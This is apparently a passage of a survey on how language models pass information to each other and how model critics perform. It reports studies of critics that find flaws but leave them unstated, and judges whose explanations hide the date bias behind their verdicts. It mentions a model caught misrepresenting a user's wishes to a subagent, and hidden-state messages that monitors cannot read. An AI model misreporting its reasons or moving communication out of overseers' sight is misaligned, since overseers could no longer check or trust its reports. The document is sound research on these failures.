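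### Information that a reader can't extract

The critics trained by Xi and colleagues helped actors even though the critics had no source of information of their own and the actors could already see everything the critics saw. This is consistent with the inequality because Shannon's measure doesn't account for the work needed to extract information.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages to illustrate the problem. An encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else.

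Their measure therefore specifies the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to it. Each rule f takes a message x, or no message (∅), and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Then

```
H_V(Y)      =  lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y), over all f in V
H_V(Y | X)  =  lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V
I_V(X → Y)  =  H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)
```

The last quantity is the usable information from X to Y. If V contains every possible rule, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. The definition requires that the reader can always ignore the message, so the average can't be negative. The usable information from X to Y can differ from that from Y to X, because some calculations are easy in one direction and impractical in the other, an assumption that modern encryption relies on.

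Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create it without adding any information in Shannon's sense. Suppose X is an encrypted text, t decrypts it, and V is the set of rules available to an ordinary reader of English. Then I_V(X → Y) is close to zero, but I_V(t(X) → Y) is large.

Qin and Zhang measured this by reversing every line in a megabyte of text and calculating how many bits a small language model needed to encode it. The model needed 2.877 bits per byte for the reversed text, but 0.742 when a tool first restored the lines. Reversing a line neither adds nor removes information, so the reduction of 2.135 bits per byte came entirely from putting the text into a form the model could use.

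A critique can do the same for a weak actor. Suppose that an actor rereading its notebook calculation picks out the wrong step only 20% of the time, and otherwise picks another step at random. By the same formula, rereading gives it 0.03 bits. If it gives the right amount of trust to the critic that is right 80% of the time, it gets 1.72 bits. Going from the solution to the critique therefore reduces the Shannon information from 3 bits to 1.72, but raises the information this actor can use from 0.03 bits to 1.72.

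An actor usually has both the solution and the critique, so the measure should capture what the critique adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines this as usable conditional information, which is the information a reader can use from one source beyond what another source already gives it. A critique that only repeats what the actor had worked out for itself provides no usable conditional information.

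*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for individual cases. This version, called pointwise V-information, is negative when a model would have predicted better without its input. Consider an actor that puts 99% on whatever step the critic names and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other seven. When the critic is wrong, the true step gets a probability of 0.0014, a log loss of 9.45 bits. Without the critique, the log loss would have been 3 bits, so the critique is worth −6.45 bits. Averaged over right and wrong critiques, the actor still gains, but only 1.10 bits of the 1.72 available. Qin and Zhang found the same pattern with irrelevant documents, which lowered the log loss on the answer for 76 of their 100 questions and raised it for 24, by as much as 11.6 bits.

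Xu and colleagues also show that usable information is easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which is very hard to estimate between long texts. When the set of rules is limited enough, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. They note that one popular method for estimating mutual information can't return a value above the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once.

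### How much of a document survives in a summary

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran into the same ceiling when they measured messages between language models in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. In their systems, a small model, the compressor, summarizes a long document, and a larger model, the predictor, answers a question from the summary alone. The summary is a relay message, a text that one model passes to the next in place of its full context. Here too, we can't tell from a wrong final answer which model made the mistake.

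Their estimator tests how closely a summary is tied to its own document. They take N documents, sample M summaries of each, and compute how probable each summary would be if the compressor had read each of the N documents. For document xᵢ and its summary zᵢⱼ, the estimate is the average over all i and j of

```
log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log [ (1/N) · Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ) ]
```

In the question-answering tests, N and M are both 20. If a summary is far more probable given its own document than given any of the other 19, its average probability across all 20 is almost exactly one-twentieth of its probability given its own document. The result is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If one other document makes the summary equally likely, the result is 3.32 bits. The result can never exceed log N, because the average always includes the summary's own document.

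He et al. call the estimator unbiased, but it can't be when the true value is above the ceiling. The largest compressors from two of the three model families reached the ceiling on patient records, and compressors with only 3 billion parameters reached it on financial reports. Once summaries reach the ceiling, the estimate can't be used to distinguish a good one from a better one. A summary also scores higher for identifying its document, whether or not it contains the answer. One that gave a patient's name but described the wrong hospital stay would probably score close to the maximum.

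Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assign high probabilities to nonsense, so He et al. used a stand-in model of 7 to 8 billion parameters from another family to calculate most of the probabilities. Using a different stand-in shifted all the estimates up or down by a constant but did not change the trends.

They used five collections of text:

- LongHealth, the invented records of 20 patients, each over 5,000 words long.
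- FinanceBench, questions about companies' financial reports. The compressor saw 21,500 tokens around the relevant passage.
- QASPER, questions about research papers on language processing.
- WildChat, real conversations with ChatGPT, which the experimenters grouped into 100 artificial users with ten conversations each.
- FineWeb, 100 long web pages with questions and creative tasks written by a model.

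For the first three, a judge model marked the answers against an answer key. For the last two, the measure was how improbable a language model rated the reference answer after reading the summary.

Larger compressors wrote better and shorter summaries. Summaries from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 led to 1.6 times as many correct answers as those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, used 4.6 times fewer tokens and conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token. Most of the gain in density therefore came from the shorter length. If the figures describe the same summaries, the total information rose by only about a fifth (5.5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 1.2), although the ceiling may conceal a larger increase. Because the larger model wrote fewer tokens, each summary on LongHealth took only 1.3% more computation. Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length but had little effect on accuracy or estimated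 information.

Enlarging the compressor, which writes the summary, helped more than enlarging the predictor, which reads it. On LongHealth, moving to the 7-billion-parameter compressor raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by no more than 12%. On FinanceBench, the larger predictor added no more than 1%. This is good evidence that a strong predictor can't make up for a poor summary, but the compressor started out very small, whereas the predictor was already large. Predictors also improved considerably between 1 billion parameters and the range of 8 to 70 billion. Pairing a compressor and a predictor from the same model family brought no advantage.

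A summary sometimes worked better than its source. On LongHealth, answers based on summaries by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers based on the full records. The summaries can't have contained more information about the patients than the records, so they must have made the relevant facts easier to use.

Estimated information also predicted performance. On FineWeb's factual questions, it had a correlation of −0.84 with how improbable the right answer was according to the reader model. But the summaries came from compressors of different sizes, and larger models may write more useful summaries for reasons the estimate doesn't capture.

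He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three groups of similar size:

- **A wrong answer in the summary (36.3%).** One summary dated a patient's heart disease to October 1995, when a kidney biopsy had led to other diagnoses. The record mentions a heart attack in 1989. The compressor had instructions not to answer the question at all.
- **No answer (33.3%).** Asked about a heart procedure in May 1995, a compressor described a hospital stay in 2020. The procedure was listed under "Other Diagnoses", away from the main findings.
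- **Missing details (30.4%).** A patient's cancer had spread to seven kinds of tissue, including the lungs, liver and bone. The summary named a brain tumour and lymph nodes and reduced the rest to "multiple metastases".

Only the last two are losses in the ordinary sense. The false date adds something the record doesn't support, and the estimator can't detect that.

The study let the predictor ask the compressor again for missing information. Estimated information rose in the second round but not in the third.

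All of this concerns summaries, whereas a critique should report a fault, which may take very few words. A critique of the notebook bill that repeated all eight steps and then praised the layout would score well on this estimator because it would be strongly tied to the solution, but it would convey nothing about which step is wrong. To measure critiques, an experimenter has to know the fault in advance and estimate how much the critique reveals about it, as in the table of imaginary critics above.

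### Structures put into words and recovered

Another way to measure the loss is to have one model put information into text and check whether a second model can recover it. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues at Apple, 2026) does this with arithmetic expressions. One model turns an expression such as C − (A + B + 2) into a short story problem, for example about a developer who owns C plots of land, sells A and then B, and keeps 2 for a park. The story must not contain mathematical notation. A second model reads only the story and writes down the expression, and algebra software checks whether it is equivalent to the original.

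The story must preserve the order of operations, which is easily lost. In the notebook problem, "take off the discount and add the tax" leaves unclear whether the tax applies to the full price or the reduced one, and step 5 gets that distinction wrong.

Suau and colleagues tested 16 models as both writer and reader, which gives 256 pairings, on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations. Among the 12 models with public weights, the reader recovered the expression 9.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% among the four commercial models. The best pairing, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, reached 92.9%. GPT-5 reading its own stories reached 91.3%, so a shared origin gave no clear advantage here either.

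Writing and reading were partly separate skills. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, recovered 64.8% of the expressions from Gemini's stories, but Gemini recovered only 4.4% from Gemma's stories. A developer who chose models by their general ability to understand text could easily put one in the wrong role.

Using many readers also helps show whether a failure came from the writer or the reader. If at least one of the 16 readers recovered the expression, the study treated the story as faithful and attributed the failures to the readers that missed it. Otherwise, it attributed them to the writer. By this rule, writers caused 73.6% of failures. Suau and colleagues call this a minimum because every smaller group of readers they tried gave a higher figure. But adding a stronger seventeenth reader could only lower the figure, by recovering an expression that all the others had missed. The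 figure also depends heavily on the weaker writers. When a commercial model wrote the story, readers caused 60% to 97% of the failures. As writers improve, therefore, readers cause a larger share of the remaining loss.

If most readers recover the same wrong expression, the story is clear but describes the wrong calculation. If they all disagree, the story is probably ambiguous or garbled. In 71.8% of errors, the recovered expression had the wrong number of operations. For stories by commercial models, the recovery rate fell from 88% for expressions with three operations to 71% for those with eight.

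To find out how much of the loss was due to prose, the experimenters gave some reader models the same expressions in formats designed for software. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters then recovered 85% to 88%, which was 18 to 20 percentage points above their best results from prose. Models below 4 billion parameters gained little, apparently because they were no better at reading the formal notation than prose. A structured message is the safer choice when the content has a definite structure and the reader knows the format.

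Training can reduce the loss. Training on about 3,600 examples that closely resembled the test, with the same operations and similar shapes, raised all ten open models tested above Gemini 3.1 Pro as writers, when judged by open-model readers. Training on an unrelated task, which used invented operations on coloured objects, improved nine of the ten by 3.3 to 16.6 points, but none caught up with Gemini.

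The test is harder than most communication between models. The prompts asked for two or three sentences, the experimenters turned off extended reasoning, and one misplaced operation counted as complete failure. Critics can normally quote a formula, and their readers can usually see the work being critiqued. The results apply best to a planner that must describe a complicated task in prose to a worker that sees only that description.

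### Passing internal states instead of text

Models don't have to communicate in text. For every token a model reads, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The final layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. When models communicate in text, the next model receives the token drawn from these probabilities but not the probabilities themselves.

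*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on avoiding this step. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, whereas Liu puts the raw capacity of a hidden state at over 40,000 bits. That contrast overstates the loss. Capacity is the number of bits a hidden state could hold, and nobody has measured how many of them are relevant to the task. Messages also contain many tokens, so a critique of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,660 bits. Identifying the wrong step in the notebook bill takes only 3.

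Sampling discards the model's alternatives and its degree of confidence. A critic that gives step 5 a 55% probability and step 7 a 40% probability may write "step 5 is wrong", just as it would if it were certain. This loss is avoidable in text, since the critic could also have mentioned step 7.

The methods Liu reviews differ in what they pass on:

- CIPHER replaces each sampled token with an average of the numerical codes for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The receiver thus gets a blend of the alternatives.
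- AC takes the hidden state of the sender's last token from a middle layer and combines it with the receiver's own. Liu reports gains of up to 27% over text on mathematics and reasoning tests.
- Interlat passes a hidden state from the last layer. It was up to 24 times faster than text on tasks with long contexts, with similar accuracy.
- Cache-to-Cache and several other methods pass the key-value cache, the stored results that let a model refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. The receiver can then continue almost as if it had read the sender's context itself.

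These gains are hard to attribute to richer messages. A hidden state is computed from the context and the model's parameters, so a second copy of the same model could reproduce it by reading the same context. Passing a cache to that copy saves time but gives it no new information. If the receiver doesn't have the context, a cache gives it access to far more of the source than a short message would, so a fair comparison would also give the source to the model that receives text. Liu asks for comparisons of this kind and warns against ranking the published results, which use different models, hardware and baselines. Agent Primitives, for instance, a system in which agents exchange caches, reports average accuracy 12.0 to 16.5% higher than a single agent's, but that comparison changes the number of agents as well as how they communicate.

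Speed also depends on the size of the transfer. According to Liu, passing internal states saves time only if

```
time saved  >  set-up time + size / bandwidth + time to convert + time to insert
```

Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. The cache for 10,000 tokens is about 1.3 gigabytes, which takes more than a second to send over a link that carries one gigabyte per second. Stored as text, the same context takes up a few dozen kilobytes. Most of the methods also require the two models to be the same or nearly the same, because numbers in the same format can have different meanings in different models.

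The greater problem for supervision is that people can't read a message sent as a hidden state. Anthropic's monitoring could catch Fable 5.1 misrepresenting a user's wishes to a subagent because the model had put the claim into words. With a hidden state, an auditor would first need a tool to interpret the numbers. Liu also cites evidence that checks on visible text can miss tampering with a cache. The survey suggests sending a short readable statement with the internal state and binding the two cryptographically. This would reveal whether anyone had altered either part in transit, but a sender could still attach a harmless statement to a harmful state. Comparing what the two parts mean remains an open research problem.

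## What do critics miss, leave unsaid or invent?

A critic has to notice a fault and then report it clearly. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI found a way to measure the two abilities separately. Later work documented other problems, including critics that invent faults and critics whose stated reasons don't explain their verdicts.

### Recognising a bad answer and explaining what is wrong

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. Each model learned both tasks, and also learned to estimate the probability that an answer contains a flaw. This made it possible to compare three abilities of the same model:

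- Generation, G, is the average quality of the model's answers.
- Discrimination, D, is the average quality after a choice between two answers. The model estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and software keeps the one with the lower estimate.
- Critique, C, is the average quality after a choice based on written criticism. The model criticises both answers, a person decides whether each criticism is valid and how serious the flaw is, and software keeps the answer with the less serious flaw.

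The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so G is 50%. Of the pairs it writes, a quarter will contain two right answers, a quarter two wrong ones, and half one of each. If the model's own estimates pick the right answer in 90% of the mixed pairs, D is 25% + 45% = 70%. If its critiques do so in only 70% of them, C is 25% + 35% = 60%. The GD gap is 20 points and the other two gaps are 10 points each. A positive CD gap means the model's estimates reflect flaws that its critiques don't convey.

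Besides the summaries, which people rated, Saunders and colleagues used four tasks that a program could check: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, alphabetizing words, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. In the addition task, a critique had to name a wrong digit and give the correct one.

The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the model could do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and logical formulas but negative for addition and the reading questions. For summaries, the CD gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their ability to write critiques still lagged behind their ability to recognise bad answers.

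Neither sign is simple to interpret. The gap can be negative because C benefits from outside checking. The critic can offer complaints it has little confidence in, and the person or program checking them will throw out the bad ones. A positive gap can arise because the model's estimates reflect cues unrelated to the particular flaw, such as a careless writer's style.

Critiques were also a weak way to tell good answers from bad ones. Using critiques to choose the best of four answers worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four. Larger models gained no more than smaller ones from having more answers to choose from. The results were noisy. One possible explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critic can't explain, and this method selects such answers.

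Unstated flaws matter for oversight because training can reinforce them. If people reward answers in which a critic finds no convincing fault, an answer with a flaw that the critic detects but doesn't state gets the full reward, and training will produce more like it. People could directly use the model's estimates of whether an answer is flawed, but they need reliable labels to train those estimates, and on hard tasks they may have none. For example, people can't label code for a type of security hole they don't know about, though an expert might confirm the hole once a critic had pointed it out.

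Although the model's critiques were imperfect, people who saw them found 45% of the flaws that others had deliberately hidden in summaries, while people working alone found 27%.

### Unstated faults in newer models

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 95.3% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so 67.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The probe did equally well on a 72-billion-parameter model but much worse on two models of intermediate size. Part of its success probably comes from recognising hard problems, since its scores differed only moderately between right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

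Reasoning models can also correct an error without reporting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and the models could still reach the right final answer without mentioning them. The models recovered from their own errors at most 1.9% of the time. Tests that use inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a critic will handle natural ones.

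What a critic reports also depends on what it is told to look for. *DistressBench* (2026) tests replies to people in crisis and examines the criteria that models' replies failed to meet. For 85.0% of these criteria, weighted by importance, the model could identify a reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but didn't otherwise consider that reply better. For only 4.1%, it couldn't tell the replies apart even when shown the criterion. A list of criteria can help with this, but *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that models concentrating on one narrow task left out safety-critical signals that they reported when asked an open question. In radiology cases, GPT-4o reported only 8% of these signals under the narrow task, and a Claude Haiku model reported 53%.

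A critic may also find a fault and understate it. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of agents that tries to solve open mathematical problems. Its critic accepted one proof that human referees later rejected for relying on an unproved technical claim. When the researchers gave the same proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions.

In these experiments, newer models still detect faults under one condition and leave them out under another. The experiments don't repeat the comparison of G, D and C, so they can't show whether the CD gap has narrowed.

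### Agreeing with a wrong solution

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a critic often approves each step of a wrong solution without checking it, which they call rubber-stamping. Their method, SCRIT, has a model write its own training critiques, and they compared three ways of producing them from the same problems and solutions:

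- A direct critic reads the problem and the solution and comments on each step.
- A contrastive critic first studies a correct solution to the same problem and notes the key ideas and likely mistakes. It then goes through the other solution, stops at the first error and writes a correction.
- A bug-injection critic puts an error into a correct solution and then criticises the result.

They trained Qwen2.5-72B on each set of critiques. The trained critics had no correct solution to consult. In the table, the first column shows how often the critic's corrected answer was right. The second combines scores on right and wrong solutions, and also requires the critic to find the first wrong step.

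| Training critiques | Correct after revision (%) | Error identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Direct | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Bug-injection | 49.0 | unstable |
| Contrastive | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The model learned little from direct critiques because many of them agreed with the solution. Training with bug-injection made it worse at correcting solutions. The errors it inserted were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, whereas OpenAI's contractors had looked for bugs that an existing critic missed. The contrastive critic did best because the correct solution gave it information that the other solution lacked.

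When the model had access to the correct solution, some of its critiques approved every step before the last, then called the last one wrong because the answer didn't match. Tang and colleagues removed many of these by keeping a critique only if the model also judged the corrected solution to be right. Without this filter, error identification fell by 3.0 points and correction by only 0.8. The filter kept 91.8% of critiques for school problems but only 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the method produces less training data for harder problems, where it is most needed.

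Remembering earlier drafts may also make a critic more likely to agree. On one of ProofCouncil's problems, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while a critic without that memory rejected all seven.

### Reporting flaws that don't exist

A critic that rejects more work will catch more faults, but it may also reject more good work, as CriticGPT's false alarms showed. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had three models review the same solutions to 100 olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions and got 52 right.

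| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% |

Gemini found the most errors partly because it rejected so many solutions. Of the 59 it rejected, 18 had correct answers. Llama wrote fluent, hedged comments and accepted nearly every solution. All three reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some of their complaints may be about reasoning that the software had cut off. The software also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. This affected 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and could have lowered both of its figures.

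A request for strictness can lead a model to invent flaws. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument that rejected a false choice between keeping customers and winning new ones. In ten reviews without any memory of earlier conversations, it never called this rejection a straw man. The researchers then gave it notes saved from a student's earlier request for blunt criticism. With each of ten such notes, it called the rejection a straw man on the grounds that nobody had proposed the choice.

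Some invented flaws begin as reading errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a Claude Opus critic checking an actor's answer to a puzzle made of numbered grids. The critic worked out the correct rule and predicted the same row of numbers as the actor, but misread the actor's row and reported a 7 where there was a 6. The actor quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its complaint.

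More reviewers won't necessarily catch such a mistake. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents endorsed a report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, although some had instructions to attack the claim. The flaw didn't exist, and a single practical test disproved it by supplying new information rather than another opinion. False reports also cause problems outside experiments. The software project curl closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

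Invented flaws are hard to count without knowing every real one. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic judged the reasoning faulty in 376 of 390 solutions, including 181 of the 195 with right answers. The researchers hadn't established how accurate the critic was, so it may have invented many of those faults, or the solutions may have reached right answers by bad reasoning.

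Comparing a critic's complaints with a list written by people can overstate how often the critic is wrong. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 complaints about scientific papers that matched nothing on such a list. The researchers judged 40 to be real limitations described in more detail than on the list, and another 27 to be plausible points the list had left out. They were judging their own system, but even by a stricter count, many of the supposed errors would probably be valid complaints.

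### Remarks too vague to act on

A critique can be vague without being false. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), a researcher read 25 model-written critiques. The most common problem, found in six, was generic advice that would fit almost any table. Five more contained faulty reasoning and five contained factual errors.

Vague critiques are often long. *GoodPoint* (2026) compares feedback on research papers and reports that human reviewers made 5.66 separate points on average, while GPT-5.2 made 20.72. Small open models in particular wrote bland, general comments, though training them on how papers' authors had responded to reviews made their comments more specific. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar habit in comments on photographs. When one photographer set the focus problem aside and asked only about composition,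 the smaller models still began with the focus and then worked through a standard list.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an automatic test for generic feedback. A judge model is given one student's answer and several pieces of feedback, only one of which concerns that answer. If the judge can't pick it out, the feedback is too generic to have told the student much. The test resembles the estimator that He and colleagues used for summaries and has the same weakness, because feedback that merely repeats the student's answer would pass.

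*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) sets a stricter standard that requires evidence. It defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts the critique as valid only if a checker limited to a fixed amount of effort upholds it. For example, "Step 5 taxes £360, but the discounted price is £324" includes a witness that can be checked in seconds, while "Please check your calculations" includes none.

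### Reasons that don't explain the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the judge's decision. Nobody can observe those features directly, so the paper proposes changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models. Each judge chose between two texts and explained its choice. The researchers added an invented label after each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points in favour of the text labelled 2025, but none of its explanations mentioned a date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention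 a date either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations for factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

A date can matter to a factual answer, since old information may be wrong, but it should hardly matter to the quality of a story. Each test used 100 pairs of texts, and the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study using the same method, also found that explanations never mentioned the labels.

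An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to an actor. If a judge rejects a story because of its date but complains about a weak ending, the ending may really be weak. But the explanation misleads anyone who reads it to find out how the judge decides. They would think the ending decided the result and miss the judge's preference for recent dates. An actor that improved its ending might still lose because of the date.

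### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so rewarding only its choice reinforces many bad arguments. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a second model in training to check the judge's reasons. That model learns from 12,000 examples with human critiques and is then applied to another 48,000 that record only which answer people preferred.

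For each pair of answers, it lists one to five points that a good critique should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing, or incorrect if the judge's critique contradicts it. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the score is

```
q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)
```

and the judge's reward is 1 + 0.5q for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. A critique with two points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 4/7, or 0.57, and earns 1.29 if the choice is right. If it had left out the incorrect point, its score would have been 0.67, so the judge does better to omit a point than to get it wrong.

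To test the result, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each critique into single claims and match them one to one with claims from human critiques. They also measured how often the judge chose correctly but gave an unreliable critique, meaning one that agreed poorly with the human's main arguments. In a version built on Google's Gemma 3 12B, removing q from the reward lowered the accuracy of the judge's choices by only 1 point, from 77.7% to 76.7%, on the dataset they used to assess critiques. But the share of right choices with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

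Even the full method scored only 19.4 out of 100 for agreement with human claims. Some of the unmatched claims may be valid, as some were in *Tree-of-Concerns*, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the score.

Human ratings of older critiques make the same point. Much the same team as SCRIT's, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people assess critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is right:

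| Human assessment | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, a right verdict was no evidence of a good critique, since 68% of the critiques with right verdicts were of high quality, compared with 78% of those with wrong verdicts.

### Judging a critique by its correction

RealCritic judges a model's critiques by the corrections it writes with them. The model reads a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrected answers that are right. A model therefore gets no credit for only guessing correctly whether the original solution is right. The benchmark has 2,093 test cases from eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

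A model may correct an answer without using its critique, as an actor can under Critique-RL's reward. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the outputs to discourage models from solving the problem from scratch, but some may still have done so. Measuring whether a critic finds the first wrong step helps to reveal such cases. In the SCRIT experiment, contrastive critiques beat direct ones by 3.2 points on corrections and 6.4 points on error identification.

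The corrected solution can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a model that was asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude falls. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. This was uncommon. Of 24 solutions with a right answer and some error in the reasoning, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

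RealCritic has the same model write the critique and the correction, so it can't show whether a different actor could use the critique. But when a separate actor makes the correction, a good critique can fail because the actor can't carry it out. *LEDGE* (2026) measures this in image generation, where a critic writes an instruction for repairing a faulty picture and a separate editing model follows it. With one editor, 51.6% of pictures passed an automatic check when an ordinary critic wrote the instructions, and 64.9% passed when the instructions were ideal. Even with ideal instructions, that editor failed to repair 60.6% of the faulty pictures, and a second editor failed on 61.3%.

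## How much of a correct critique does the receiving model use?

Language models, like the image editors in the LEDGE experiments, fail to act on some of the correct criticism they receive. Measuring this loss requires a critic whose advice is nearly always good, so that most of the remaining failures come from the model that receives the advice.

### Ten attempts with a critic that knows the answer

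Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, set up such a test by giving the critic the answer key:

1. The actor answers a question, and software checks the answer.
2. If it is wrong, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the question, the correct answer, a worked solution where the dataset has one, and all earlier attempts and critiques. It then explains which step went wrong or how to reach the answer, with instructions not to reveal it.
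3. Software blanks out anything in the critique that would give the answer away, such as the letter of the right option or any accepted spelling of a name.
4. The actor reads the whole history and tries again, up to ten times.

The actors were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU and MMLU Pro), science questions (GPQA), five-digit multiplication, and the same multiplication with the numbers read in base 16.

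The Llama models also received two other types of feedback. Binary feedback indicated only that the actor's answer was wrong. For self-generated feedback, the actor's own model wrote the critique with access to the answer key.

Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the three Llama models, scored about 47% on AIME with binary feedback and 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques. On GPQA, its score was 85.9% with binary feedback and 96.5% with the critiques. The other two models scored 27 and 33 points higher on AIME with the critiques than with binary feedback, and 7 and 13 points higher on GPQA. Binary feedback allows just as many attempts, so these gains come from the content of the critiques.

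The receiving models used much of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues found 122 trivia questions that Llama 3.3 answered correctly in fewer than about 10 of 100 tries. With feedback, it answered 75.4% of them correctly.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four attempts and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below their estimated ceiling, a gap of between four and eight problems. On GPQA, they stayed 3 to 8% below it. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% on multiplication in base 16.

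The ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary actor that applies all the feedback it gets. Jiang and colleagues refer readers to their error analysis for the calculation, but that analysis contains no formula. According to a footnote, poor feedback lowers the ceiling, so it is probably 100% minus the share of problems that stayed unsolved because the feedback was bad. If so, Claude's ceiling on AIME was 100%, because Jiang and colleagues attributed none of its errors there to the feedback. A score 15% below the ceiling would then mean only that 15% of the problems were still wrong.

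### Resistance or inability?

OpenAI's o4-mini read the full record of each problem that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to resistance, meaning the actor failed to apply clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to the critic. In a question about insurance, for example, GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer but kept giving the actor a legal theory that led away from it.

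In a sample, human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications. But some of the percentages are based on very few problems. For example, six errors of one kind and one of the other would give the 85.7% to 14.3% split on GPQA.

The larger problem with this definition of resistance is that it also covers an actor that tries to follow a critique but can't do the step. On TriviaQA, critiques aren't allowed to name the answer, so they are little help to an actor that never learned it. In base-16 multiplication, the critiques could include all the intermediate products, so that the actor only had to add them up, but it still usually failed. Both Claude models succeeded at ordinary multiplication even though the software hid those products. They could clearly use feedback about multiplication, so their failures in base 16 look more like trouble with the arithmetic than with using feedback.

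Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of resistance. A GPQA question has four options, so an actor that has had three different answers rejected can find the right one by elimination. With binary feedback, up to ten attempts and all its earlier answers visible, Maverick still got 14% of the questions wrong. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had ruled out.

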